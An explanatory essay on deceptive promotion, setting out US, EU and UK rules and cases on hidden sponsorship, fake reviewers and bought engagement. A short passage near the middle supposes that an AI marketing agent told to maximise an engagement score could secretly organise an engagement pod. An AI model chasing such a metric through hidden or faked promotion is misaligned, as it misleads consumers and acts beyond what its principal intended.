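# Where legitimate growth tactics end and deceptive promotion begins

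## The tactics in dispute and three ways they can mislead

Deceptive promotion is publicity that leads people to a false belief relevant to what they buy, whom they trust or what they pay attention to. A billboard with the maker's name on it is clearly honest about its source, and a shop that takes money for goods it does not have is clearly committing fraud. Many of what marketers call growth tactics, which are cheap and quick ways to win attention and customers, fall between these two cases, and it is often unclear whether a given tactic is honest. The question has become more practical as firms hand publicity work to AI systems, which may have to pick a tactic with no manager watching.

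### Six practices

Influencer gifting means sending free products to people with an audience, either hoping or requiring that they post about the products. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive commerce, discuss a typical case in their published answers to marketers, in which knife makers send free knives to a YouTube creator who covers hunting and camping, hoping for a review but not requiring one. For the price of a knife, the maker can get praise from someone viewers already trust. The creator can be honest with viewers by adding one sentence saying that the company gave them the knife. The staff advise including it even if the creator feels sure that the gift didn't affect the review, because viewers may see it differently.

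In ambassador seeding, a firm gives ordinary users perks or pay to recommend it to people they know, who listen to a friend in a way they rarely listen to an advertisement. An honest ambassador mentions the reward in each post. FTC staff considered an ambassador whom a trade association paid to promote a conference on Twitter for five hours a week. They concluded that the paid relationship still mattered when the ambassador endorsed the event in unpaid hours. A conference badge on the ambassador's profile page would not be adequate disclosure, because many readers would never see it.

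In employee advocacy, staff praise their employer or its products from their personal accounts. The firm reaches the people its employees know, in a personal tone that its own account cannot match. Here too, a short disclosure in the post ("I work there") keeps it honest. Naming the employer on a profile page is not enough, because people see the post in a feed and may not know what the employer makes.

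An engagement pod is a group whose members agree to like and comment on one another's posts. *Influencer Cartels* (Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar, 2024) studies nine pods for Instagram influencers that ran in Telegram chat rooms. Before submitting a link, a member had to like and write meaningful comments on at least the last five posts submitted by others, and software enforced the rule. The seller here is the influencer, who sells promotion to advertisers. Many advertisers pay smaller influencers according to past engagement, so more comments mean a higher price. The pod's activity also leads to further engagement, because Instagram gives more exposure to posts with more engagement and tends to show people what the accounts they follow have liked.

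The closest thing to an honest pod is probably a group of people who share an interest and might have read one another's posts anyway. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar make a rough calculation that an advertiser who pays for pod engagement as if it were natural gets 60–85% of the value when the pod admits only posts on a set topic, and 3–18% when it admits anything. But even the better pods hide their agreement. The FTC staff tell authors who trade book reviews to disclose the arrangement, even though no money changes hands, because a bad review could end it. Reviewers can do this in the review itself, but a "like" has no room for a disclosure.

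Reply automation is software that finds conversations and posts replies in them without a person writing each one. Someone on a forum asks which invoicing program to use, and a minute later an account recommends the seller's. The seller can join thousands of conversations this way, just when somebody is about to choose. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining astroturfing*, mentions a similar service from RedRover, which advertises an "army of agents" that publishes blog posts and Reddit content, partly to shape the material AI systems use in their answers. A reply bot used honestly would post under the seller's own name, be labeled as automated, and stay out of threads where the product does not answer the question.

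Finally, persona-based posting is promotion through an account built around a character, whether or not the character is labeled as invented. Some of these characters are virtual influencers, which the law firm Revision Legal describes as hyper-realistic, human-looking, computer-generated figures run by AI software. They give the seller a spokesperson who always follows the script. A persona account can be honest if nobody could mistake the character for a person. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), which set out how the agency applies the law to recommendations, include a "dog influencer", a dog with a social media account and a large following. Followers know that a person writes the dog's posts, but they cannot see the owner's deal with a dog-food maker unless the owner mentions it.

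### What counts as deception

The dictionary meaning of "deceive" is to cause someone to believe something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) finds this too broad, because it would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as a deceiver. It would also count Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and accidentally leaves him expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers, such as Chisholm and Feehan, accept that people can deceive by accident. Many others, including Carson and Saul, hold that deceiving requires intent, and they use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

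Even those who require intent disagree about how much is needed. On Carson's account, a deceiver need not believe the claim is false, as long as he doesn't believe it is true. If Michael persuades Gertrude that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is, and it turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her on this account. A promoter who vouches for a product he has never tried is in the same position.

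Philosophers also disagree about whether silence can deceive. Chisholm and Feehan count it as deception to let someone go without a true belief, while critics answer that keeping a person ignorant differs from making them mistaken. The distinction matters when a reviewer hides a payment. A reader who never learns about the payment is ignorant of it, but if that reader wrongly concludes that the reviewer is independent, this is deception even under the critics' narrower definition, provided that the reviewer intended it.

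US consumer law sets most of this aside. In a 1983 letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) stated a test with three parts:

- There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer. Nobody has to show that it actually misled anyone.
- The consumer in question is one "acting reasonably in the circumstances". A seller of Danish pastry does not answer for the few people who think that all of it comes from Denmark. But misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, and where a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would react.
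- The matter must be material, which means likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does regarding the product.

Intent is not one of the three, but it can serve as evidence. The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended to convey it, and infers that an implied claim is material if the seller intended to make it. The agency also doesn't ask whether consumers' preferences are objectively justified. In the knife example, viewers are therefore entitled to give less weight to reviews of free products, even if this reviewer is fair-minded.

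The same post can therefore be deceptive under one definition and not the other. Philosophers usually treat "deceive" as a success verb, so a fake review that fools nobody is only an attempt to deceive. Under the legal test, that review is deceptive if it was likely to fool people. The legal test also covers careless sellers who did not intend to mislead, but excludes falsehoods too trivial to affect anyone's choice. The legal definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to publish, because they can estimate beforehand whether a post is likely to mislead.

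Neither definition requires a false sentence. A post might read, "I carried this backpack to work for three weeks, twice through heavy rain. My laptop stayed dry. Best bag I've owned." Every word is true, but the writer works for the company that makes the bag, and readers take the post for a customer's report. If the writer intended this, the post is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a palter, a truthful statement that intentionally implies a falsehood. The FTC instead looks at the overall impression, which it describes in a phrase borrowed from a court as "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". It holds that leaving something out can deceive even when nothing in the text is literally misleading.

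The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) describes a case much like the backpack example. In 2010, the agency charged that employees of a public relations firm had posted reviews of a client's games in Apple's app store without saying whom they worked for, and that the reviews therefore appeared to be the independent opinions of ordinary consumers.

### Three features that mislead

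The backpack post is an example of concealed sponsorship, which means hiding a payment, gift, job or other tie that the audience would take into account. In endorsement law, a tie is a "material connection" if it could change how much weight people give the endorsement and they would not expect it.

Now suppose the post appears under the name and photograph of a nurse who cycles to her shifts, but a copywriter invented her. This is fabricated identity, which means presenting a speaker who does not exist, or who is not the person or kind of person shown. The FTC Guides treat pairing an endorsement with someone else's image as deceptive if it misrepresents a material attribute of the endorser. A label saying that the maker paid for the post would reveal the sponsor, but readers would still believe the nurse was real.

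A company can also mislead readers by buying four hundred likes for a post that a real customer wrote, unpaid and under her own name. The post is genuine, but the likes give readers a false idea of how many people agree with her. This is manufactured consensus, which means making support look more numerous, independent or spontaneous than it is. It also works on ranking systems. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) explains that these systems favour popular items because popularity serves as a stand-in for quality, which gives people a reason to inflate the numbers. Trend simulation, which means posting from many accounts so that something seems already popular, does the same on a larger scale.

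These features often occur together. Astroturfing disguises an organised, funded campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary people. It combines concealed sponsorship with manufactured consensus and frequently adds invented people. Rijo traces the word to the US senator Lloyd Bentsen, who in 1985 reportedly said that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, the artificial turf. He was talking about a wave of letters and postcards supporting legislation that the insurance industry wanted.

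These ways of misleading people are separate from making a false claim about the product. If the backpack leaks, the post is wrong about the backpack, and a buyer can find that out by using it in the rain. Using it would not expose the employee, the copywriter or the bought likes. The FTC considers an advertisement that misleads people about its nature or source deceptive even if everything it claims about the product is true. The agency has brought cases on that ground alone. One concerned a bookseller whose mailed advertisement looked like a book review torn from a magazine, with a ripped left edge, part of an unrelated article on the back, and a sticky note that read "Try this. It works! J." The complaint did not challenge what the advertisement said about the book.

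### Marketing agents and open instructions

A marketing agent is an AI system that plans and carries out promotion with some independence, and its principal is the person or firm it acts for. Several are already on sale. *Dream machine* (2026) lists Pomelli, a small-business marketing agent from Google Labs, and AdsGency, an autonomous agent for paid marketing, along with advertising agents from Amazon and TikTok. Some systems divide the work among several agents. In *Pixie* (2026), a coordinating agent works with specialised agents that analyse how advertisements perform and whom they target on platforms such as Meta and Google. Marketing agents can also run for long periods. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (2026) analyses an 11-month randomised trial in which marketers curated the messages to an app's users during one phase and an autonomous agent took over in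 the next.

Such agents mostly work within tactics that people have already chosen, such as paid advertisements or messages to existing customers. In the brand campaigns that *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) surveys, the brand owner still decides what to release.

An instruction like "get us attention" removes that boundary. It specifies a result but not the means, and each of the six practices can achieve it, honestly or otherwise. A test prompt in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) shows how brief such an instruction can be. The prompt gives the agent a product to advertise and a set of posting norms, requires a public post every round, and allows private messages to other agents. The stated goal is "Maximize your engagement score." After each round, the agent receives its score and the most successful posts. Without the norms, the prompt would give the agent no reason to prefer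 a good joke to a pod, which it could organise through private messages alone.

Feedback does not fill the gap, because a like from a pod member counts the same as one from a delighted customer. *Agentic Artifact Creation* calls audience response a noisy proxy for commercial goals, and it is surely a worse proxy for honesty. The principal may have pictured a clever video and never thought about invented nurses. So the agent chooses the tactic, and before posting it has to work out whether the tactic deceives.

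There are four main views on where legitimate promotion becomes deceptive. The one closest to endorsement law holds that hidden sponsorship deceives because people cannot weigh a recommendation properly without knowing the speaker's ties to the seller. A second view holds that the wrong lies in false identity, because a testimonial is worth something only if the person giving it is real and is who they seem to be. A third holds that faked popularity does the harm, because both people and ranking systems treat numbers as evidence. Defenders of these tactics regard them as ordinary marketing, which audiences have long known how to discount.

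## The view that hidden sponsorship is what deceives

People usually trust praise less once they learn that the speaker gains from it. Consumer regulators consider it deceptive to hide that gain, because listeners then give the praise more weight than they would if they knew. FTC staff call the idea common sense and ask marketers to imagine meeting someone who raves about a new product, then finding out that this person works for the company that sells it.

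A made-up example shows why the argument does not depend on anyone lying. Suppose that half of all backpacks are good. An independent reviewer praises 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so her praise raises the chance that a bag is good from 50% to 80%. Another reviewer gets his bags free and wants to keep getting them. He praises 95% of the good ones and 85% of the bad ones, so his praise raises the chance only to about 53%. Even if he sincerely loves the bag he is reviewing, a reader who thinks he is independent will be much too confident that it is good, because she can't tell this review from his generous ones.

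Hidden sponsorship also harms honest reviewers. If sponsored and independent reviewers are equally common and readers cannot tell them apart, praise from either raises the chance to about 63%. Readers then have less reason to rely on the independent reviewer's praise, even though she has done nothing wrong.

Critics of stealth marketing, which is promotion that hides its commercial purpose, also argue that it harms relationships. Martin and Smith (2008), in *Commercializing Social Interaction*, object that it deceives people, intrudes on them and exploits their social ties. Kennett and Matthews (2008), in *What's the Buzz?*, discuss a person who shows off a new purchase to a friend without mentioning the reward for doing so, and argue that such marketing corrupts friendship. People listen to friends partly because they assume friends have their interests in mind, and a secret reward gives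 the friend a different reason to speak. This objection applies even if the product is excellent and the buyer never regrets it, while the argument from missing information is weaker in that case.

### The Endorsement Guides

The FTC turns this view into a rough procedure in its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023. A marketer has to work out whether a post is an endorsement, whether the endorser has a material tie to the advertiser, whether the audience already expects that tie, and, if not, how to disclose it.

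An endorsement is a promotional message that people are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. The FTC gives the example of a customer who posts that a new dog food has made their dog's fur softer. The post is not an endorsement if the customer simply bought the food. It is also not an endorsement if the store gave a free trial bag to everyone who had bought the maker's older brand, because the maker did not ask for reviews and the customers would not assume that it expected any. But if the customer belongs to a program whose members receive free products and review them, a positive review is an endorsement. People can also endorse a product without praising it in words, such as by tagging a brand or visibly enjoying a game on a live stream.

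Ties other than money can also matter, including family relationships, early access to a product, the chance to appear on television, and free goods unrelated to the product under review. Some ties are too small to count, but FTC staff decline to name a threshold. They suggest that a free copy of a 99-cent app might not affect readers much, but an extra $100 would.

Nobody has to disclose a tie to the advertiser that the audience already expects. A film star who is paid a million dollars to praise a food in a television commercial doesn't have to mention the money, because viewers assume stars are paid. Viewers also expect a doctor in a commercial to receive a fee, but not a percentage of sales, so the advertiser must disclose the percentage. On social media, the doctor must disclose even the fee, because people may take her post for an independent professional opinion.

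Under the FTC's general test for deception, hidden sponsorship is deceptive if it would mislead a significant minority of the audience. FTC staff use this standard to answer the objection that everybody knows influencers take money. Only some influencers do, and many followers cannot tell whether a particular post was paid for.

The disclosure has to be "clear and conspicuous", which the FTC defines as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Online it must be unavoidable, so a note that appears only after the reader clicks "more" is not enough. A video that praises a product in both pictures and speech needs a disclosure in both. A platform's built-in label may be inadequate, for instance if it appears for five seconds in small white text on a light background. FTC staff consider "Gifted" too vague on its own, but "Gifted by" followed by the brand's name should be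 sufficient if the endorser received only the product.

Some arrangements remain deceptive even with a disclosure. If a manufacturer pays genuine customers $20 each to write positive reviews, the FTC considers the reviews deceptive even if all of them mention the payment, because the customers had to write praise to get paid and weren't merely influenced by the money. This goes somewhat beyond the argument about hidden stakes, since a reader who knew the full terms could ignore the review. The reason seems to be that an endorsement must reflect an honest opinion, and a review with a fixed verdict may not.

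Sellers, endorsers and the agencies that bring them together can all be liable. The FTC expects sellers to tell endorsers what to disclose, check that they do, and act if they don't. However, the Guides are the FTC's interpretation of section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on deceptive practices, and do not have the force of law.

### The Consumer Review Rule

A company that breaks the Consumer Review Rule, which took full effect on October 21, 2024, faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the template for the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025). The penalties matter because the FTC has had trouble getting money from companies by other means. As Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* explains, the Supreme Court held in 2021 that the agency could not obtain restitution under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, and monetary settlements fell sharply in the following years.

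Section 465.4 of the Rule prohibits a business from offering an incentive for consumer reviews that express a particular sentiment. The condition can be implied, so a seller may not hint that a discount is for people who leave five stars. The section still permits a discount for an honest review of any kind, but the Guides call for the reviewer to disclose the discount.

Section 465.5 requires officers and managers who review their own company's products to disclose their position. A company must not circulate a testimonial by an employee or agent without a disclosure if it knew or should have known about the relationship and the audience would not know. Officers and managers who ask employees or close relatives to write reviews can also break the Rule if a review appears without a disclosure and they discouraged disclosure, failed to ask for it, or should have noticed that it was missing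 and did nothing. General invitations to all purchasers to write reviews are exempt.

The Rule covers a narrower range of conduct than the Guides, as the law firm Hinch Newman notes in *How Marketers Must Comply with FTC Consumer Review Rule*. A "consumer review" must appear on a site or platform at least partly dedicated to such reviews, so an influencer's post on her own Instagram page probably falls outside section 465.4, even if the brand demanded praise. A junior employee who reviews the company's product on his own initiative doesn't break section 465.5 either, because the duty to disclose one's own review applies only to officers and managers. The FTC defines "officers" and "manager" in the Rule but not "agent", so it is unclear whether a paid ambassador counts as an agent. All of these people could still be deceiving their readers under the Guides.

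### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including using editorial content to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for the promotion. A regulator who proves this doesn't also have to show that the omission was likely to affect anyone's choice, whereas in the US that likely effect, called materiality, is part of the test.

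The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps that item and adds a ban on reviews that conceal an incentive. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for such breaches without first going to court.

The word "paid" in the EU blacklist is difficult to apply. In *Peek & Cloppenburg*, a 2021 case about a fashion retailer's promotion in a magazine, the EU's Court of Justice held that payment does not have to be money, but that there must be a definite link between the benefit and the publication. A free dress given in exchange for a post clearly qualifies as payment. If the brand sends the dress with no agreement and only hopes for a post, the link is much harder to prove, and a regulator might have to rely on the directive's general provisions against hiding commercial intent. Under the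 US Guides, a free product can be a material connection even if the seller asked for nothing in return.

### Gifts with and without conditions

In the FTC's example of an unconditional gift, a tool manufacturer sends an expensive lathe to a woodworker who makes videos, hoping that he will post about it. He uses it in his projects and comments favorably. The videos are deceptive if he doesn't disclose the gift and a significant minority of viewers don't know about it. Even though the manufacturer asked for nothing, it should tell him when it sends the lathe that he needs to disclose it, and then check his videos. FTC staff advise brands to ask recipients to tag them so that the posts are easy to find, and think that a few months of checking would usually be reasonable.

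If the manufacturer required a video but let the woodworker reach their own verdict, the woodworker would need to make much the same disclosure. Disclosure would not be enough if the manufacturer required the video to be favorable.

Much of the pressure on reviewers falls between these cases. FTC staff say that people who receive free products may worry about losing them if they write something negative, even if the seller has told them to be honest. Suppose a brand sends its spring range to 100 people, then sends its fall range only to the 60 who liked the spring one. The brand has never asked for praise, but its reviewers will soon work out that praise keeps the products coming. On a review site, this might count as an incentive conditioned "by implication" on a positive review. The Rule's wording can be read either way, so a cautious brand would choose recipients without looking at their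 earlier reviews.

It is also unclear how long a gift matters. FTC staff considered a player who received a $60 video game in exchange for streaming it and still streams it a year later. They thought viewers probably wouldn't care about the gift by then, because someone still playing after a year probably likes the game. They would likely take a different view of a $50,000 car.

Even gifts that every reviewer discloses can mislead shoppers. If reviewers who receive free products give more stars, they raise the product's average rating, and a shopper who looks only at the average never sees their disclosures. The staff's remedy is to put a notice beside the average.

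### Ambassadors

The FTC applies the same reasoning to ordinary users. In one example, a college student earns points for each post about a company's products, exchangeable for concert tickets or electronics. The student should disclose the points, and the company should take steps to ensure this. FTC staff consider "#ambassador" too ambiguous and think adding the brand's name makes it clearer. Readers can't tell from a contest hashtag that only praises the product, such as "#XYZ_Rocks", that the writer is hoping for a prize.

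These rules work better for public posts than for conversation. Spoken statements can be endorsements too, so an ambassador who recommends a brand of coffee over dinner should arguably mention the perks, but the company can't check whether she did. FTC staff accept that sellers can't monitor short-lived posts, such as Instagram Stories, in real time, and tell them to approve paid posts in advance, which isn't possible with a dinner conversation. Sellers therefore have the least control over conversation, the setting that most concerns Kennett and Matthews. They could avoid this problem by rewarding ambassadors only for public posts, but seeding would then lose much of its appeal.

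### Employees

Employees have to disclose their jobs even when nobody asked them to post. Even sharing one of the company's own posts can require a disclosure if the post promotes a product, though writing "Check out my company's great new product" is enough. FTC staff don't expect a firm with thousands of workers to monitor everything they post unprompted, but it should remind them of its policy and ask for a correction if it learns of a review that doesn't disclose the reviewer's job.

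Once a firm actively encourages reviews, FTC staff hold it responsible for monitoring them "despite any difficulty in doing so". A manager who asks employees for reviews without telling them to disclose their jobs also risks breaking section 465.5. The FTC was pursuing such conduct long before the Rule. *How FTC Rules Affect Employee Generated Marketing* cites a 2015 settlement with Sony and its advertising agency Deutsch LA, whose employees had promoted a Sony games console on Twitter without revealing the connection.

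FTC staff see nothing inherently wrong with several influencers posting text that a brand has written, provided it is true of each of them, and the same should go for employees. An accountant who posts that her employer's running shoes "got me through my first marathon" deceives people if she has never worn them, even if she begins by saying where she works. It's less clear whether two hundred employees deceive anyone by all posting the same true sentence with the same disclosure, because readers learn where they work but may think that each person decided what to write.

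Disclosing a job may also not be enough when the employer rewards employees for posting. The FTC doesn't require every detail of a connection, only enough for people to evaluate its significance. "I work there" is probably sufficient if frequent posters get a company mug. If the firm pays $200 per post, readers who see only "I work there" may think the employee is posting out of pride in the company rather than for the money. The FTC's treatment of app reviews suggests that this disclosure would be inadequate, since a reviewer who discloses a free app but not the $50 that came with it has not disclosed enough. A bonus for positive reviews on a retail site would likely violate section 465.4 whatever the employees disclosed.

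### How often people disclose

Most influencers don't follow the disclosure rules consistently. In a sweep that the European Commission published in February 2024, national authorities examined the posts of 576 influencers and found that 97% published commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it as advertising. The 20% is a share of influencers, not posts, so someone who labeled nine out of ten advertisements would be in the other 80%.

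Using data on more than 100 million Twitter posts, Ershov, He and Seiler (2023) estimated in *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?* that 96% of sponsored posts carried no disclosure, and that the share fell only slightly over time. The estimate depends on their method of detecting undisclosed sponsorship, which could misclassify posts by enthusiastic fans as paid endorsements. But even if half of the posts they classified as undisclosed sponsorship were unpaid, the share would still be about 92%. At rates like these, readers can learn almost nothing from a missing label about whether a post is independent.

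### What the FTC has enforced

The FTC has done little about influencers in recent years. Mon (2026), a lawyer who writes about advertising, reported in August that the agency had brought no enforcement actions against influencer campaigns since sending warning letters to a dozen influencers and two trade associations shortly after it revised the Guides in 2023.

The FTC has paid more attention to reviews and testimonials. On December 22, 2025, it sent warning letters under the Consumer Review Rule to ten unnamed companies. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Issues Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) reports that the agency relied on consumer complaints and on information from the companies. The letters were not formal findings, but recipients had five business days to describe how they would comply. The template letter's example of misconduct is a company paying employees for getting five-star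 reviews from friends and family. DLA Piper (2025) knew of only one case at that point in which the FTC had alleged a violation of the Rule. That case, against Growth Cave, focused on false earnings claims but included testimonials from people who had not disclosed that they worked for the company.

The FTC made a similar mixture of allegations against Publishing.com, in a settlement announced in April 2026. The company sold courses on self-publishing e-books for up to $1,995, and the main allegation was that it misled customers about how much they would earn. The FTC also alleged that some of its glowing reviews came from employees and relatives of its two principals, without disclosure, and that it offered prizes, cash and extra services for positive testimonials and sometimes made refunds conditional on them. The company and its principals agreed to pay $1.5 million, less than the $4 million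 in the FTC's settlement with the supplement seller TruHeight. The order, now final, requires them to disclose unexpected ties to endorsers and any incentives for reviews.

According to an analysis on Mondaq, the FTC brought the claims about undisclosed ties under section 5 rather than the Consumer Review Rule. Timing may be one reason, because the company had been selling its programs since 2018. The rule's definitions may also have mattered, because section 465.4 covers reviews on review platforms but not testimonials in a company's own marketing.

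Relatives and employees who pose as satisfied customers are clearly deceptive under almost any view of deception. The harder cases in the Guides, such as the example of the woodworker's lathe, remain the FTC's opinion of what section 5 requires, and recent enforcement has barely tested them.

### Private lawsuits

Customers have begun to bring their own lawsuits. The Guides give them no right to sue, as Lustigman and Spina (2025) explain in *Influencer Marketing Partnerships Face Rising Litigation Risk*, so plaintiffs have turned to state consumer protection laws. In the first half of 2025 they filed class actions against the clothing sellers Shein, Revolve, Alo Yoga and Beach Bunny Swimwear and the drinks company Celsius, and named individual influencers as defendants too. Kelley Drye's *Two New Lawsuits Target Influencer Campaigns* describes essentially the same allegations in each case.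 The plaintiffs say they bought products after seeing influencers' posts, did not realize the influencers were paid, and would not have paid those prices had they known.

The Revolve complaint, which seeks more than $50 million, alleges that Revolve charges 10–40% more than competitors for similar products, and that its influencers disclose their ties to other brands but not to Revolve, according to Morgan Lewis' *Influencer Marketing Class Actions on the Rise* (2025). If the claim about disclosure is true, ignorance of the rules is a poor excuse. The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, had already raised concerns about Revolve's disclosures, as Loeb & Loeb note in *Revolve Faces Legal Scrutiny Over Influencer Marketing Practices*. A public ruling on the merits now looks unlikely because a judge sent the case to arbitration in September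 2025, based on the retailer's terms, as The Fashion Law reported in *Revolve Nabs Win as Court Sends “Undisclosed” Influencer Ad Case to Arbitration* (2025).

*Beyond the FTC*, by Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass, reports that the court dismissed an earlier plaintiff's case because the plaintiff, a Mr. Pop, had not identified the posts that influenced his purchase or provided evidence of economic harm. The court also held that a breach of the Guides does not by itself violate Florida's consumer protection law.

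This exposes a weakness in the view, at least as a basis for compensation. The FTC has to show only that hiding a tie is likely to mislead people about something that matters to them. A customer has to show that it cost her something, which is hard if she would have bought the product anyway. The plaintiffs try to solve this problem by claiming that hidden endorsements push up the price, so that every buyer overpays, including those who never saw a post. But Revolve might charge more than its competitors for other reasons, such as better service or a more fashionable name, and the plaintiffs would have to separate these from the effect of the posts.

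The suits have continued in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Ghost Advertising* (2026) describes a class action filed in New York on June 16 against the sportswear company Gymshark, which allegedly paid large numbers of influencers without ensuring that they disclosed it. The plaintiff says she would not have bought her leggings without the misleading posts. Mon (2026), in *Class Action Targets Army of Fitness Influencers*, suggests that shoppers may want to err on the side of assuming that influencers are paid. That is sensible, but it hurts reviewers who bought the product themselves, because readers will discount their opinions too.

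## The view that a false identity is what deceives

A post can disclose who paid for it and still mislead people about who is speaking. If the invented nurse's backpack review carried a sponsorship label, readers would still think the nurse was real. People who hold that a false identity is what deceives see the readers' mistaken belief as the main problem.

Proponents of this view start with why people listen to testimony. A customer who reports that her laptop stayed dry knows something the reader doesn't, because she carried the bag in the rain. She also has something to lose by lying, since friends may stop trusting her, strangers can ask her awkward questions, and in some cases she may be breaking the law. An invented customer has no experience of the bag and nothing to lose. If the maker has tested the bag in the rain, it can publish the test under its own name. Inventing a customer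 adds only the false impression that somebody outside the company has checked.

In the earlier made-up example, an independent reviewer's praise raises the chance that a bag is good from 50% to 80%. An invented reviewer praises every bag, so her praise leaves the chance at 50%. If half of the reviewers are invented and readers can't tell which, praise raises the chance only to 60%.

### The ban on reviewers who do not exist

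Section 465.2 of the US Consumer Review Rule covers invented customers. A business may not write, create or sell a review or testimonial that "materially misrepresents, expressly or by implication" that the reviewer exists, that she used the product, or what her experience of it was. This applies to a business that writes the fake itself whether or not it knew the content was false, but a business that buys a review or circulates a testimonial breaks the section only if it knew or should have known. FTC staff explain in their answers about the Rule that advertising agencies and public relations firms can also be liable for fakes they write, as can influencers who lie about having used a product.

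The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive includes a similar ban in its blacklist, which forbids traders from falsely presenting themselves as consumers. A later amendment added a ban on submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews. A hotel owner who reviews his own hotel as "a guest from Lyon" breaks the first ban even if everything he writes about the rooms is accurate, because he is posing as a customer.

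### TruHeight

Vanilla Chip, a Nevada company trading as TruHeight, sells supplements that supposedly make children and teenagers grow taller. Its growth gummies cost $45 a bottle. The FTC announced a complaint and a proposed settlement with the company and its two founders in April 2026, and made both final in July. Because the company and its founders settled, no court has ruled on the allegations.

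According to the FTC's final complaint, *In the Matter of Vanilla Chip LLC*, the company's website carried several thousand five-star reviews until at least November 2024, and employees who had not used the products wrote "numerous" of them. One fake parent described how a 13-year-old daughter came in to show that she was taller and, when measured, had grown an inch. Another claimed that a doctor had been worried about a girl's bone growth, and that she then grew about three inches in four months. In its April announcement, the FTC attributed all of the several thousand reviews to employees, but the complaint, which is the formal charge, is worded more cautiously.

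In 2021 and 2022 the company also offered real customers free products for five-star reviews on Amazon, and later it offered them a 10% discount for five-star reviews on its own site.

In May 2023, TruHeight hired a contractor to run automated Facebook and Instagram profiles, which replied to the company's posts and to people who had engaged with its pages. The FTC counts about 176 profiles. The contractor reported 156 bought from a vendor and around 20 made in-house. ChatGPT generated the comments, and some of them purported to describe customers' experiences with the products. One founder, Eden Stelmach, told the contractor to use VPNs (services that hide where a connection comes from) and different IP addresses so Facebook would not detect the profiles.

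That October, Stelmach complained that the platforms had suspended almost 50 of the bots in a week and that "the bots are not sounding or looking like real people". The contractor replied that 97 of the accounts still worked, about as many as it had expected, and that only 15 in 100 comments were being flagged.

This exchange is good evidence for the view. The comments helped TruHeight only while people believed actual customers had written them, and Stelmach was paying for that false belief. Labeling each comment "posted by TruHeight" would have ended the deception, but it would also have removed the company's reason for posting them.

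The FTC's final order imposes a $4 million judgment on the company and its founders. Because they cannot afford the full amount, the order suspends the rest once they have paid $750,000. They will pay half as much as Publishing.com. The FTC told a public commenter on the settlement that the money is for consumer redress. The order forbids the company and its founders to misrepresent whether a reviewer exists, whether she used the product, or what her experience was. It also bans them from buying reviews whose verdict is set in advance and from making unsupported health claims.

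The case is a limited test of the Rule because the FTC alleged a violation of section 465.2 only for reviews on the company's website after the Rule took effect. It challenged the bot profiles under section 5 of the FTC Act, and the emails it quotes about them date from 2023. Comments under a company's Facebook posts may not count as "consumer reviews" anyway, although a comment that describes a customer's experience could be a testimonial.

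It's also hard to know whether the FTC would have pursued TruHeight if the gummies had worked. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2026) is mostly about the health claims and mentions the fake profiles only in a footnote. But the count about fake reviews doesn't depend on whether the products work.

In another case, Premium Home Service allegedly invented repair businesses. The Justice Department, acting on a notification from the FTC, and the Illinois attorney general sued the company and its owner on May 11, 2026. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that the company allegedly employed no technicians but listed the businesses at addresses near each customer's home. The owner, employees and relatives allegedly posted five-star reviews of these businesses, bought more, and used pictures of real people to make them look genuine. Customers paid for repairs that the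 company often failed to arrange.

### AI-generated sellers

TruHeight's contractor worked with text, but sellers can now also give an invented person a face and a voice. Semafor's *AI fuels a social media marketing scam* (July 2026) described Instagram and TikTok accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers that posted AI-generated videos of bullies picking on teenagers for trying to sell Christian clothing, alongside links to buy the clothes. Meta and TikTok require labels on such videos, but these had none. Some of the accounts went offline after Semafor contacted the platforms. It is not clear who ran the accounts or whether the clothes arrived.

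The view also covers cases that don't depend on testimony. TruHeight's fake parents need viewers to trust their opinion of the product, but viewers don't need to trust these teenagers' opinion of a sweatshirt. People may buy one because they feel sorry for the teenager or share the teenager's faith. In that case the false identity is the whole reason for the purchase, and the video would be dishonest even if the sweatshirt were excellent.

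The best available figure for the cost of such posts is $1 to $3 each. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, attributes this estimate to Zuhair Lakhani, co-founder of the AI advertising startup Doublespeed, who thought one person could easily handle the work. Lakhani was talking about fake political influencers, but a seller could use much the same tools. Someone in his business also has reason to describe the technology as cheap. At $3 a post, the $120 that TruHeight charged for its "Max Height Kit" would cover 40 posts.

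### Labels for synthetic people

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires businesses to tell people about certain uses of AI, has applied since August 2, 2026. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that it did not change the substance of the transparency duties. The one grace period gives providers whose systems were already on the market until December 2, 2026 to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duty to label deep fakes visibly is already in force.

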